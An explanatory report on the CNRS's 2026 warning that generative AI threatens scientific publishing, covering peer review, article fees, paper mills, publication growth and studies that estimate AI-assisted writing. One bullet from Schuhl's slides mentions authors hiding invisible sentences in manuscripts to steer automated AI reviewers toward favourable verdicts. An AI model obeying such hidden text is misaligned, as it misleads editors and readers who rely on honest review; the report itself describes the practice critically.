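# The CNRS warning that generative AI threatens scientific publishing

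## What the CNRS said, and how scientific publishing works

The CNRS (Centre national de la recherche scientifique) is France's national research organisation. On 7 September 2026 it published an article on its website about fraud in research papers involving generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. The article was titled *Quand l'IA menace l'édifice des connaissances scientifiques* in French and *When AI threatens the very foundations of scientific knowledge* in English. The CNRS argued that such fraud is multiplying and worsening an existing crisis in scientific publishing. That afternoon the French technology site Clubic reported the message more starkly, as a warning that the world's scientific publications could collapse.

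The date was also significant because on 7 and 8 September the CNRS hosted, at its Paris headquarters, a conference of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), an alliance of more than 970 organisations that want to change how institutions judge researchers for jobs, promotion and funding. That probably partly explains why the article begins with fakes and ends with a case for reforming research assessment.

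Four people speak in it. Guillaume Cabanac, a professor at the University of Toulouse, looks for fraudulent papers. Machine-written prose is hard to tell from human prose, so he searches for bits of chatbot exchanges that authors forgot to delete, such as a sentence beginning "As an AI", which he calls a smoking gun. According to CNRS Le Journal (2022), about ten publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, had approached Cabanac and two fellow fraud detectives about using their tool to screen papers before publication.

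Claudine Pique directs the Mission for Scientific Integrity, the CNRS office that handles reports of invented data, manipulated data and plagiarism. She considers it an offence for researchers to hide their use of AI, but does not object to the use itself. Her office has already received several reports of undeclared AI-written documents. She also blames the pressure to publish, which she thinks pushes researchers to produce articles instead of doing science.

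Her colleague Lucienne Letellier adds that authors are responsible for everything in a manuscript, including whatever a machine wrote. Two months later, Section 2 of the National Committee for Scientific Research (CoNRS), a panel that evaluates CNRS researchers and candidates, took the same position in its *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026). Letellier doubts, however, that one French organisation acting responsibly can do much while the pressure to publish persists everywhere else.

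Alain Schuhl, the CNRS's former Deputy CEO for Science, argues that when authors pay to publish, publishers have every incentive to split one piece of work into several papers. He speaks at greater length about how the CNRS has reformed its assessment of researchers, and he gives AI and predatory journals (journals that charge a fee and do little or no checking) some credit for forcing that change.

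### From manuscript to citation

Many researchers first post a manuscript describing their results on a public server such as arXiv, as a preprint that anyone can read but no reviewer has yet assessed. They then send it to a journal. A manuscript sent to a journal, conference or preprint server is called a submission. The journal's editor may refuse it straight away, which is called a desk rejection, or invite other researchers in the field to assess it, which is called peer review. The reviewers, who are usually unpaid, advise the editor, who makes the decision.

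Larivière (2025), in *Est-ce la fin de l'évaluation par les pairs?*, traces peer review to a committee that the Royal Society of London set up in 1752 to choose papers for its journal. Written reports came in the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1936 Albert Einstein still found the practice improper, and when the *Physical Review* showed one of his manuscripts to an anonymous expert, he withdrew it and took it elsewhere. The journals *Science* and *JAMA* established the modern form of peer review only in the 1940s.

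Peer review also checks less than outsiders tend to assume. Reviewers judge whether a manuscript is coherent and fits what the field knows. They do not repeat the experiments and generally cannot see the raw data, so, as Larivière says in his slides, the process does not detect fraud. It is not very good at detecting honest mistakes either. He describes a small experiment in which 300 reviewers received a 600-word article containing eight errors. The median reviewer found two, nobody found more than five, and a fifth of the reviewers found none.

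If the journal accepts the paper, somebody has to pay for publishing it. Readers' libraries may pay through subscriptions. In the author-pays model, authors or their institutions pay an article processing charge (APC), and the article is then free to read. Under diamond open access, institutions cover the costs, and neither authors nor readers pay. Schuhl objects to APCs partly on financial grounds and partly because they reward journals for accepting papers. As an example, he has shown an audience a text about neurosurgeons practising on Saturn, in a country called Illusionland, which a journal wanted to charge $1,945 to publish.

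Later papers cite the published one. Databases count these citations and turn them into bibliometric indicators, such as a researcher's h-index or a journal's impact factor, which committees have long used to decide careers. A paper is therefore valuable to its author even if nobody reads it, and businesses have grown up to meet the demand. Paper mills sell fabricated or low-quality papers, or places on their author lists. An advertisement reproduced in Fraisier-Vannier's *(Més)usages des LLM pour la production scientifique* (2025) offered first authorship for $800, third for $700 and fifth for $600, all after a discount.

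When a published article turns out to be unsound, the journal can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Outsiders often start the process. In *Fake Science*, Cabanac (2024) describes how his screening software flags suspect papers, a handful of scientists and hobbyists examine them and post criticisms on the public forum PubPeer, and publishers eventually act. By 2024, the volunteers had obtained more than 3,000 retractions. Cabanac's main worry stems from the fact that a retracted article stays in the reference lists of papers that already cite it.

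### The wall and the headline

Cabanac compares knowledge to a wall in which every finding is a brick and a retraction leaves a gap. Honest scientists may have built on a finding before anyone knew it was bad, so he wants a retraction to trigger a re-examination of the papers that cite the retracted work. The CNRS supports his argument with counts of retracted articles and of the papers that cite them, and offers a tool, BibCheck, for authors to check their own bibliographies.

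The English text is alarming, but it contains no prediction that publishing will collapse, and the word "collapse" does not appear in it. The CNRS's French headline and introduction are equally alarming. They describe an edifice under threat and a worsening crisis, and they name open science and scientific integrity as principles for responding.

The claim that generative AI threatens to make the world's scientific publications collapse comes from the headline of a Clubic article, *Le CNRS alerte sur l'IA générative* (Boero, 2026). Boero goes on to describe an editorial drift that had become uncontrollable. The French grammar leaves it unclear whether the CNRS or the journalist is predicting the collapse, because the clause about it modifies "generative AI" and does not depend on the verb of warning. Most readers will have attributed the prediction to the CNRS.

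The word "edifice" led easily to a headline about collapse, but Clubic's headline changed what was in danger. Cabanac fears for the body of knowledge, partly because publishing is producing too much, whereas the headline has the publications themselves collapsing. The CNRS's own information service was calmer. The next morning, LaLIST's *Quand l'IA menace l'édifice des connaissances scientifiques* (2026) summarised the article as an effort to fight abuses that tarnish the quality and reputation of research.

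### The Open Science Day of November 2025

Clubic's account was closer to the mood inside the CNRS than the September text alone would suggest. Ten months earlier, on 25 November 2025, the CNRS had devoted its seventh Open Science Day to a bleaker subject, the "announced demise" of scientific publications. The programme, *La mort annoncée des publications scientifiques ?* (2025), included sessions on the announced end of reviewers and the announced end of readers. All three titles had question marks, but Schuhl, then still Deputy CEO, left the question mark off when he put the day's title on one of his slides.

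He also supplied the day's most quotable line. Generative AI, he said, has brought about a system that cannot keep its old standards "because there are no longer any authors, reviewers or readers", as the CNRS's *Scientific publications* (2025) records. The slides for his talk, *Science ouverte et évaluation individuelle des chercheurs et des chercheuses* (2026), make clear what he had in mind:

- Machines generate articles, and paper mills sell them.
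- Reviewers may be machines too, and authors can hide sentences in a manuscript, invisible to a human reader, that steer an automated reviewer towards a favourable verdict.
- Researchers cannot keep up with the volume, so they use tools that summarise many articles at once, and some articles never have a human reader at all.

This is plainly an exaggeration if it describes the whole literature. The lowest estimates that the CNRS reported from the same day put paper mills at between 1% and 3% of scientific articles. But it accurately describes what can now happen to a single paper, which can go from writing to summary without a person paying attention. Didier Torny, a CNRS sociologist, gave evidence for this in his abstract for the CNRS programme, where he pointed to published texts with leftover prompts, garbled phrases and absurd figures. Such glaring errors suggest that no one read the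 texts closely before they were published.

Vincent Larivière, who studies scholarly communication at the University of Montreal, told the meeting that researchers publish too much because institutions reward them for it. He said this is a political problem that AI will not solve. In his own talk, he asked whether peer review was finished and answered that it depends on the field and the circumstances. He said the case for dropping it is easier to make in some fields, such as particle physics.

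The growth figures support his view more than they support blaming AI, though the CNRS muddled them. In its report of the day, the CNRS wrote that the main bibliographic databases grew by nearly 50% between 2016 and 2020. *The strain on scientific publishing* gives apparently the same figure, about 47%, but for 2016 to 2022. On those dates, growth was slower than the CNRS implied, and nearly all of it came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

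### The argument as a chain

The CNRS has never set its case out in order. Put together from the September article and the November meeting, it runs like this:

1. Researchers advance by publishing more, and publishers that charge APCs earn more by accepting more.
2. Language models, the kind of generative AI that produces text, make a paper cheaper to write, whether it is honest or fake.
3. More weak and false papers therefore reach journals.
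4. The researchers who review them cannot keep up, and more bad papers get through.
5. Later authors cite those papers, and the errors spread.
6. Scientists, and then the public, lose confidence in the literature.

Some of these links are much better supported than others. The rewards for volume are the best established, and they don't depend on AI, since the CNRS's figures for its own spending on fees cover 2017 to 2020. The September article mostly assumes that AI has increased the number of papers by making them easier to write. It refers to "AI-driven overproduction" without estimating how many papers AI has added, and its statement that "all or at least a part" of the fake articles come from AI would be true even if only one did. The link to overloaded reviewers comes from the November meeting and hardly appears in the September article.

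Cabanac's subject is contaminated citations, and he argues that point in the most detail. Letellier addresses lost trust. She says the public, the press and politicians are already sceptical of science, at a time when disinformation and conspiracy theories are common, and gives this as a reason for researchers to behave well. Her comments are not evidence that machine-written papers caused the scepticism.

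Nobody can observe the number of false papers directly. A collaborator of Cabanac's explains in Polytechnique Insights' *Scientific fraud* that researchers can count only the cases they detect, and that the available tools miss many. A rising count may therefore reflect more fraud or better detection, and a low count is weak evidence that fraud is rare.

The later steps of the argument also depend on more bad submissions leading to more bad publications. If editors and reviewers stop the extra papers, they lose time, but the literature stays about as sound as it was.

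### What "collapse" could mean

Nobody quoted in the September article expects journals to stop appearing, and rising output makes that unlikely. "Collapse" could still mean any of three different failures, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Peer review could run out of reviewers. Editors would spend longer finding them, decisions would slow down, and some manuscripts would get only a token reading. By Larivière's figures, an editor needed 3.8 invitations to secure two reviewers in 2013 and 4.8 in 2017, and he estimates 7.2 for 2025. The first rise came years before the current language models. In November 2026 Jalal Fadili, who heads the CNRS's centre for AI and science, told the magazine *L'Usine Nouvelle* that peer review was at breaking point and that reviewers now use language models for help, according to a notice in LaLIST's *L'évaluation de la recherche par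 les pairs* (2026). Such help could shorten delays while making the reviews less valuable, so shorter delays would not prove that peer review was working well.

Publication could also stop indicating quality, even if every review arrived on time. Lionel Maurel, who helps run scientific publishing policy at the CNRS, thinks this has already happened. He told the November meeting that about 90% of preprints end up in some journal, so review no longer decides whether a paper is published, only how prestigious the journal is. Olivier Dumon of the publisher Elsevier, who defended the value of journals at the same meeting, said that his company rejects around 80% of submissions. Both figures can be true because rejected papers mostly go on to other journals, taking up more editors' and reviewers' time at each one. Dumon said that an article is rejected an average of 2.6 times before a journal accepts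 it. A high rejection rate is also a weak guarantee of quality, since a flood of poor manuscripts would raise it without improving the papers that are accepted. On this evidence, readers may still learn something from the journal's name, but much less from the fact that a paper was published.

Cabanac worries that readers could no longer rely on the literature. The damage a bad paper does depends on how it is used. Mentioning a retracted article in passing in an introduction does not affect the citing paper's findings, but relying on one for a dose or a key measurement may invalidate them. Citation counts do not distinguish between the two. This difference matters most in medicine. In its introduction to an interview with David Rochefort, a CNRS specialist in academic journals, La Vie des idées (2026) put the number of articles affected by invented data or references at no fewer than 3,000,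 some of which inform treatment decisions.

Torny is less gloomy about this problem than the title of his session suggests. He wrote for the CNRS programme that visible errors undermine the authority of published texts to state facts, but also open their claims to discussion by many more people. The volunteers on PubPeer, for example, are less inclined to trust a paper just because it is published, and they check it.

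## Fees and career rules that rewarded volume before generative AI

Publishers and researchers had good reasons to turn out more papers long before a machine could write one.

A subscription journal earns about the same from libraries whether it publishes 100 or 120 articles in a year. A journal that charges APCs earns a fee for each article it accepts and nothing for those it rejects, although its editors must handle both. Reputation restrains such a publisher, because few authors will pay for a journal that their employers do not respect. In *The strain on scientific publishing*, Mark Hanson and three colleagues describe publishers as wanting to publish as many papers as possible, subject to a quality constraint that varies by brand. Subscription publishers also have some incentive to publish more, because a larger stock of articles helps them negotiate higher subscription prices.

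Sylvie Rousset, who directed the CNRS's open research data department, warned in slides that if APCs funded every journal, rejection rates could fall and quality with them (Rousset, 2023). The evidence for this is mixed. Hanson and his colleagues found no general link between a publisher's growth and its rejection rate. MDPI and Frontiers, both funded entirely by APCs, grew very fast, but MDPI's rejection rate fell while Frontiers' rose.

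The committees that reward researchers can count papers much faster than they can read them. Labbé (2026) argues in *The perverse effects of turning scientific papers into accounting units* that metrics and rankings now shape the core logic of publishing. David Rochefort, the CNRS journals specialist, told Larrouqué (*Les publications scientifiques à l’heure de l’IA*) that project funding requires "deliverables", so researchers also publish to justify money they have already received.

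### One study, three papers

Suppose five researchers have tested a drug in mice and have results on dose, side effects and survival. They can write one paper or split the results across three, a practice researchers call salami slicing.

The median fee for an article in a fully open-access journal was about $2,900 in 2025, according to Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*.

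| | One paper | Three papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees to publishers | $2,900 | $8,700 |
| Entries across the five authors' publication lists | 5 | 15 |
| Reviewers needed, at two per paper | 2 | 6 |
| Experiments done | the same | the same |

The publisher gains $5,800, which the funder or university pays. Each author gains two publications, and the later papers can raise the authors' citation counts by citing the earlier ones. Readers now have to find all three papers to learn whether the dose that prolongs survival is also the one with the side effects.

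Other researchers have to review the extra papers. Pier and Romary, in *Excessive growth in the number of scientific publications*, a post on the French Open Science website, suggest that researchers need to review about ten articles for each one they write. That ratio would follow if each manuscript had two reviewers and journals rejected four manuscripts in five. By this rule, a team that splits one paper into three needs to do about thirty reviews instead of ten.

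Schuhl blames APCs for giving publishers an incentive to split articles, but authors do the splitting, and a fee paid from their own grant ought to discourage them. The fee encourages splitting only when somebody else pays it, which is increasingly common. Under "transformative agreements", libraries pay a publisher in advance so that their researchers can publish without paying a fee themselves. Matthias and colleagues expect authors covered this way to care less about price. Boukacem Zeghmouri (2025), in *La publication scientifique*, quotes a Frontiers press release about a German agreement that lets researchers publish "an unlimited number of peer-reviewed articles". An author with a deal like that pays no fee for a second or third paper and only has to do the work of writing it.

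### What France pays

The CNRS spent €1.8 million on APCs in 2017 and over €3 million in 2020. The September 2026 article repeated these figures, which Schuhl had given in an earlier interview, CNRS's *Publication costs*. He added there that the CNRS had paid nearly €1.3 million more in other charges, such as fees for colour images. Between 2017 and 2020, its payments to Frontiers rose by 139% and to MDPI by 746%.

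French institutions' spending on article processing charges (APCs) rose from an estimated €9.0 million in 2013 to €30.1 million in 2020, according to *Past and future article processing charges (APC) for French institutions*, the poster for Blanchard, Thierry and van der Graaf's *Retrospective and prospective study of the evolution of APC costs* (2022). The main cause was growth in fully open-access journals, without which the bill would have grown by 69% instead of tripling. The study drew on about a million articles published by authors in France from 2013 to 2020. It identified those that had carried a fee and had a corresponding author in France, on the assumption that this author pays, and estimated any missing prices. The French research ministry published the study, and the CNRS sat on its steering committee, according to Ouvrir la science's *How much do APCs cost French research institutions?*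 (2023).

To look ahead, Blanchard and colleagues modelled prices from those years and ran the model to 2030 under four assumptions:

- If trends continue unchanged, France pays €50.6 million.
- If authors move faster to fully open-access journals, it pays €68.7 million.
- If more authors deposit free copies in archives, and subscription journals that sell open access article by article give way to fully open-access ones, it pays €38.5 million.
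- If 90% of articles carry a fee and the other 10% appear in diamond journals, it pays €168.7 million.

The CNRS's "close to 200 million" is the last of these, rounded up by more than €30 million. Blanchard and colleagues called that scenario a theoretical ceiling. The CNRS left out the cheapest scenario and the cost of subscriptions, which was €87.5 million for France in 2020 and would reach €97.5 million in 2030. On current trends, fees and subscriptions together would cost France about €148 million in 2030. If the whole world switched to APCs and subscriptions disappeared, France would pay at most about 14% more than that. The alarming outcome would be for France to pay the high fees and keep paying for subscriptions.

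Nobody seems to have redone the national estimate. The Académie des sciences (2025) still relied on the 2020 total when it announced a free publishing model with the CNRS in December 2025. The most recent French data come from *Bilan de l’enquête APC 2025* (2026), a survey by Couperin, the consortium that negotiates with publishers for French institutions. The 106 institutions that replied reported 4,503 APCs in 2024, costing €11.71 million. Because participation was voluntary, the survey cannot show whether France is on course for €50 million, but its average of about €2,600 per APC suggests that prices have risen. In 2020 Blanchard and colleagues found averages of €1,745 in fully open-access journals and €2,488 in subscription journals.

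The burden also varies widely by field. ISSN (2023), the registry that assigns identifying numbers to periodicals, wrote in its summary of the study that 30% of French articles in biology and medicine carried a fee, compared with 1% in the humanities and social sciences. APCs therefore help explain overproduction much less in history than in oncology.

### What the world pays

Chérifa Boukacem-Zeghmouri, an information scientist at Lyon, told the CNRS's Open Science Day that researchers had paid nearly $9 billion in APCs between 2019 and 2023. Her slide attributed the money to five publishers, but the estimate covers six. It comes from *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers for open access* (Haustein, Schares and colleagues, 2024), which multiplied each journal's list price by the number of open-access articles it published and arrived at $8.35 billion, or $8.97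 billion in 2023 dollars. The estimate understates the worldwide total because it omits every other publisher. It also ignores most discounts and waivers, so it overstates what the six publishers were paid.

Matthias and colleagues extended the work to 14 publishers and to 2025, and estimated $15.1 billion over seven years. After inflation, annual spending went from $0.93 billion in 2019 to $3.74 billion in 2025. Spending grew by 303% and the number of articles by 238%, which means that the average fee per article rose by about a fifth. (Two of the authors have a financial interest in a lawsuit against four of the publishers over these fees. Their data are public.)

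The same estimates show that the two publishers that had done most to expand output under the fee model were publishing fewer articles as ChatGPT spread. Frontiers published about 30% fewer articles in 2023 than in 2022, and its fee income fell by a quarter. MDPI's output fell by 17% between 2022 and 2024, though higher prices kept its income steady. Matthias and colleagues think the declines may be linked to paper-mill scandals and to Web of Science, a leading index, dropping some journals in March 2023.

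### More papers per scientist

Hanson and his colleagues counted about 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, a rise of 47%. They put annual growth at about 5.6%, although their totals work out at about 6.6% a year. Five publishers accounted for some 70% of the increase, led by MDPI with 27% and Elsevier with 16%. Elsevier and Springer grew mainly by adding journals, while MDPI and Frontiers put far more articles into each journal, mostly through special issues, which are themed collections that guest editors often run. In 2022 MDPI took an average of 37 days from submission to acceptance, while several older publishers took more than 130.

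APCs made this strategy profitable, but BMC and PLOS also charge authors and neither shifted to special issues in the same way.

The CNRS has given two figures for the number of articles published in 2023: 3 million in its report of the November meeting and 4.5 million in the September article. Hanson and his colleagues counted only journals listed in both Scopus and Web of Science, two selective commercial indexes, and adding a year's growth to their 2022 figure gives almost exactly 3 million. The higher figure probably comes from a broader database that includes many more journals. Rochefort makes the same distinction, citing some 3 million articles in the two indexes and 5 million in a study that used other databases. The 10,000 retractions cited by the CNRS amount to 0.33% of the lower CNRS total and 0.22% of the higher one.

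Scientists are harder to count, so Hanson and his colleagues used new PhDs in OECD countries as a proxy. After checking the result against UNESCO data on researchers, they concluded that the number of working scientists had grown little, if at all. Frontiers objected in *Bad bibliometrics don’t add up for research*, where its executive editor, Fenter (2024), argued that article growth was linear, that the pandemic had disrupted PhD graduations, and that direct counts showed researcher numbers rising continuously. He attributed the growth in papers to wider education, more research spending and the rise of China.

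In a response to that post, Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024) showed that an exponential curve fitted the data slightly better than a straight line, and that the number of researchers began to plateau around 2017, well before the pandemic. The shape of the curve matters little here because output rose by nearly half either way. The number of researchers, which matters much more, remains the weakest part of the case.

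The CNRS says that the number of scientists grew by 16% and cites Pier and Romary's post, but the post doesn't give that figure. It says only that the scientific community is growing little, if at all. The number of papers per scientist rose by about 27% if the 16% figure is right for 2016 to 2022, and by the full 47% if the number of scientists did not grow.

Older studies found that the number of papers grew no faster than the number of researchers. *The Memory of Science* (2016) attributed the 4% annual growth in papers between 1997 and 2012 largely to growth of 4% to 6% a year in the number of researchers. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found that the number of authors in that field grew faster than the number of papers between 1990 and 2012. But *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews, 2025) reported Larivière's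 calculation that papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023. Either most of that doubling came after 2012 or the sources define a researcher differently.

More papers per scientist need not mean worse science. In their later slides, *The drain on scientific publishing*, Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2025) called the growth in articles "mostly a good thing", partly because it includes more replications and more results that would once have gone unpublished. They complain that the number of people available to check the papers has stopped growing.

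### Politics or labour

Larivière, who handled the *Strain* paper as an editor at the journal that published it, calls overproduction a political problem because rewards for publishing more cause the overload in peer review. A tool that finds reviewers faster or drafts their reports eases the overload but leaves those rewards in place, so authors will probably submit enough papers to fill whatever capacity it frees. Only the institutions that hire, promote and fund researchers can change the rewards. Pier and Romary agree. They compare the problem to climate change and doubt that purely technical means will solve either.

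In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released, the physicist Singh (2022) complained in *Plea to publish less* of overproduction, "unnecessary fragmentation" and pay-to-publish journals.

However, AI arguably changes the nature of the problem. Although the old rewards had no limit, the work of writing restricted how many papers people could produce. A team that split its mouse study into three papers still had to write all three, and anyone who wanted thirty needed a lot of time or the money to pay a paper mill. Schuhl's remark that there are no longer any authors is consistent with this view. Rochefort gives the example of a person who takes an open health database, asks a language model to look for correlations, and has it write a whole series of articles, including methods and conclusions. One journal's submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's launch, according to Semafor's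 *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), though a single journal is weak evidence of a wider trend.

The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns why researchers write surplus papers and the other how much work each paper takes. Faster writing would do much less damage if nobody gained from a longer publication list, so Larivière's remedy still applies. But his diagnosis also needs to account for writing speed, because the same rewards that produced a manageable surplus when each paper took weeks to write may produce an unmanageable one when a draft takes an afternoon.

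If the labour argument is right, the increase should be steepest where writing was much of the work, as in reviews, computational work and reanalyses of public data. It should be slight where the experiment itself takes years, as in studies of ageing in mice, because a language model cannot shorten the experiment. Fees should matter too. An author who must find $2,900 for every paper still has a reason to limit how many they publish, while one who has a prepaid agreement or posts preprints for free has almost no reason left.

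## What language models change in the writing of papers

By December 2025, about nine in ten open-access biomedical papers showed signs of help from a language model. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, based this figure on word counts because many authors do not disclose their use of AI. The figure does not establish that machines wrote nine in ten papers, or that AI has increased the number of papers.

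### Estimating AI use from word counts

Detectors that judge one text at a time are unreliable. The word "notably" in an abstract doesn't prove that a model wrote it, because people used the word long before ChatGPT. But if the word suddenly becomes much more common across thousands of abstracts, something must have changed. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) therefore estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection rather than classifying single documents.

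Researchers start with texts from before ChatGPT and have a language model produce its own versions. They count how often each word appears in the two sets, then work out which mixture of the two would best match a new collection. For a single word, the equation is:

P = (1 − a)H + aM

The word appears in a share H of human-written abstracts, M of machine-written abstracts, and P of abstracts in the new collection. The unknown is a, the share of the new collection that is machine-written.

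Suppose "notably" appears in 4% of human-written abstracts, 44% of machine-written ones and 14% of a journal's new ones. Then the machine-written share of the new abstracts, a, is (14 − 4) / (44 − 4), or 25%. Out of 1,000 new abstracts, humans would have written 750, 30 of them with the word, and machines 250, 110 of them with the word. The total is 140, which matches the 14% observed. Real studies use hundreds of words at once and choose the value of a that makes the observed text most likely.

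M is the weak point, because nobody knows which models and prompts the authors used. If their tools put "notably" in only 24% of abstracts, the same 14% would mean that machines had written half the abstracts. Errors of this size do occur. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 that put the AI share at 35% and 18%.

Their own method does not require an estimate of M, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word. On the trend of 2018 to 2022, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Since M cannot exceed 100%, at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%, of the abstracts had help from AI. The researchers then looked for sets of words so common in AI-generated prose that almost every AI-assisted abstract would contain at least one, which brings this minimum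 close to the true share. In simulations, it came within two percentage points. For 2024, the method gives 31% of abstracts, well above the minimum of 13.5% reported for that year in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025).

These percentages count papers with any trace of AI, so a paper with one AI-polished paragraph counts as much as one drafted entirely by a chatbot. The share of AI-assisted text is much lower. By the new method, 52% of full biomedical papers from 2024 showed signs of AI. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of AI-assisted sentences in papers from the same archive, which was still below 20% when the data ended in 2024. Authors also use AI more for some parts of a paper than for others. Holzwarth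 and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and found signs of AI in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections.

H can also mislead, because people write differently. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) applied a single worldwide benchmark to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and got an estimate that AI had written 4.4% of the text on average and 17% in economics and management. For 2025, such a benchmark overstates AI use in the United States and Britain and understates it in Russia, Brazil and Japan. Human style also changes over time, as some writers pick up words common in AI text and others start to avoid them.

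Even a perfect estimate based on word counts would cover only the prose. It could not show whether an author checked the AI-generated text or also used AI to do the analysis.

### Do authors who use AI publish more?

The most prominent evidence that language models change the writing of papers comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts, built a detector from the differences in wording, and ran it on all the abstracts.

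They treated an author as having adopted AI from the first month in which one of the author's abstracts crossed the detector's threshold. They then compared the monthly output of these adopters, before and after that date, with the output of similar authors whose abstracts never crossed it. The comparison covered 168,553 authors and left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. These were the estimated increases in output:

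| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

(The text of the paper gives 43.0% for the second group on arXiv, but a figure caption assigns that number to all authors with East Asian names.)

These figures only partly support the prediction that AI should increase output most where writing is much of the work. SSRN fits the prediction, but bioRxiv, where many papers report laboratory experiments, does not. Some biologists may have used AI to finish old drafts, or may simply have begun to post more of their papers as preprints.

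Differences between groups of authors suggest that AI helps most where English is an obstacle. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% of those from English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues found that the AI-written share of text rose by about 10 percentage points in papers from China and by 3.5 in papers from the Netherlands, where people speak English very well. The share also rose faster in papers whose corresponding authors had fewer publications and citations.

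Science benefits when language models help researchers who struggle with English publish sound results, even though someone still has to review the papers. The CNRS's warning about overproduction takes little account of this benefit.

### The dispute over the size of the gain

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the *Science* paper's method of dating adoption can make output appear to rise when it has not.

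If a faulty detector flags 30% of papers at random, an author who averages one paper a month and never uses AI will appear to become more productive after the first flag. The month before that flag contains, by definition, no flagged papers, and such months tend to have fewer papers overall. If papers arrive at random, the author's expected output for that month is 0.7 papers. Afterwards it returns to one a month, which looks like a 43% increase.

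Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis on arXiv to see whether this happens with real data, and got a rise of about 43%. When they replaced the AI detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find", the rise was about 45%, and with random flags it was about 35%. When they ran the detector on papers from before ChatGPT, authors still seemed to speed up by about 12%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They accepted that the distortion is real but argued that it is too small to explain their result. The size of the false rise depends on how often the detector flags a paper, and theirs flagged about 15% of papers at the looser of two thresholds and 5% at the stricter. Flagging papers at random at the same rates produced smaller rises than the detector did. They also tried methods that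 avoid the problem. Authors whose papers the detector had flagged in 2023 published 17% to 25% more in early 2024 than in early 2022, although this test had no comparison group. In another test, with a comparison group that included authors who would adopt AI later, the gain was about 7%, which they consider a minimum.

After this exchange, it seems likely that AI users do publish more, but the original figures of 36% to 60% are probably too high. Kusumegi and colleagues now defend only the direction of the effect, not its size. They have never claimed to show that AI caused the difference, because people choose whether and when to adopt AI. For example, a researcher with three papers to finish has more reason to try a chatbot than one with none.

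Other studies have the same weakness. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a comparison of social and behavioural scientists in which AI users published 15% more in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. Liu and colleagues found only a modest positive link between AI use and output among biomedical authors, whose average output fell slightly after ChatGPT's release.

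If half of all authors adopted AI and each then produced 15% more, total output would rise by roughly 7.5%. The literature was already growing by about 6% a year before ChatGPT, so this is little more than one year's growth. However, the data in the *Science* paper end in June 2024, and later models can do much more than tidy prose.

### Complex prose and weaker papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

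More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. These submissions included rejected papers.

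The likely explanation is that elaborate academic prose used to take skill and time, so it was a sign of the care behind a paper. A chatbot can now produce it with little effort from the researcher. Editors who rely on polish to sort manuscripts will therefore make more mistakes. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead judge papers by famous names and institutions, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI helps.

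The reversal does not prove that AI makes research worse. Authors with weak results may use AI more, and reviewers may mark papers down for sounding like a chatbot. The publication measure is also biased against recent work, since a preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to pass peer review. The ICLR scores avoid this last problem but not the other two.

Researchers who adopted AI cited about 12% more books and slightly newer work, and they did not cite famous papers more often. This counts against the fear that chatbots would send everyone to the same few sources.

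### Has the literature itself changed?

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whole disciplines instead of individual authors. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They fitted a trend line to each series of yearly averages and tested whether its slope changed after 2022.

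Vocabulary variety showed no significant break in any of the five disciplines, and the use of technical terms kept growing much as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike in topic since 2015, but this trend slowed slightly after 2022. Health and life science papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases, such as those in standard statements about licences, ethics and funding.

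Of the 14,484 common words tested, 7% did change in frequency, which is a lot in three years. After 2022, 796 surged, 199 declined, and 71, including "delve", rose and then fell. Bekkerman and colleagues call these changes negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in their collection, but most of those must be rare names and fragments.

The number of papers also grew faster after 2022. In computer science, the yearly increase went from about 1,000 to about 4,500 papers in Asia, and from about 1,200 to about 3,500 in North America. Growth also sped up in physics, and Bekkerman and colleagues link the changes in both fields to language models. The case is weak for computer science, because ChatGPT also made AI a far more popular subject to study, so physics is better evidence. In the health and life sciences, output jumped in 2023, especially in Asia, but the researchers attribute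 this mainly to recovery from a slump during the pandemic.

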